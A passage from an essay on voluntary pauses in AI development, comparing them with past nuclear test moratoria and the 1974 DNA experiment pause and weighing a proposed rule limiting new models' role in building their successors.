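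The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty. The pause lasted nearly three years, although France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. Scientists have also held back. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and researchers largely complied until a conference agreed on safety rules the next year.

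By comparison, the AI companies' pauses look like an early and fairly weak form of a familiar kind of restraint between rivals. Rivals suspect one another, leaders can wait more easily than followers, and voluntary promises last while they are easy to keep. Existing theories of arms races explain all of this. The events of 2026 give little reason to think that competitive pressure has changed in kind.

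AI's role in building its own successors could still make a difference. Amodei proposes a law under which a much more capable new model could not help develop the next one for an initial 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. If each generation takes 120 days to build, a 14-day wait reduces the number built each year only from about 3 to 2.7. But if AI systems could produce a successor in 30 days, a 90-day wait would reduce it from about 12 to 3. The rule would therefore slow competitors most when they were moving fastest. A company that secretly ignored it would also gain the most then, because it could build four generations while its rivals built one.

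A more convincing test of restraint would be a pause that put a company at a disadvantage. At the present rate of progress, a company that paused for a year would fall behind by a factor of about eight in the length of task its models could complete. If a company that was level with its rivals paused for even six months, without an accident prompting it, and kept to the pause after a competitor released a better model, it would be hard to maintain that competition leaves companies no choice. Embedded evaluators would have to confirm that the company had stopped. A similar pause by the United States and China, with inspections that both trusted, would be stronger evidence still.

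Competition would seem harder to resist if a rival moved ahead and Anthropic therefore resumed training in January without meeting its own security standard. That case alone might only show that Anthropic's managers had lost their nerve. Dafoe's and Hendrycks's accounts would describe the industry well if one company after another delayed its models, lost customers and then gave up the delay, while companies that had never slowed down grew.
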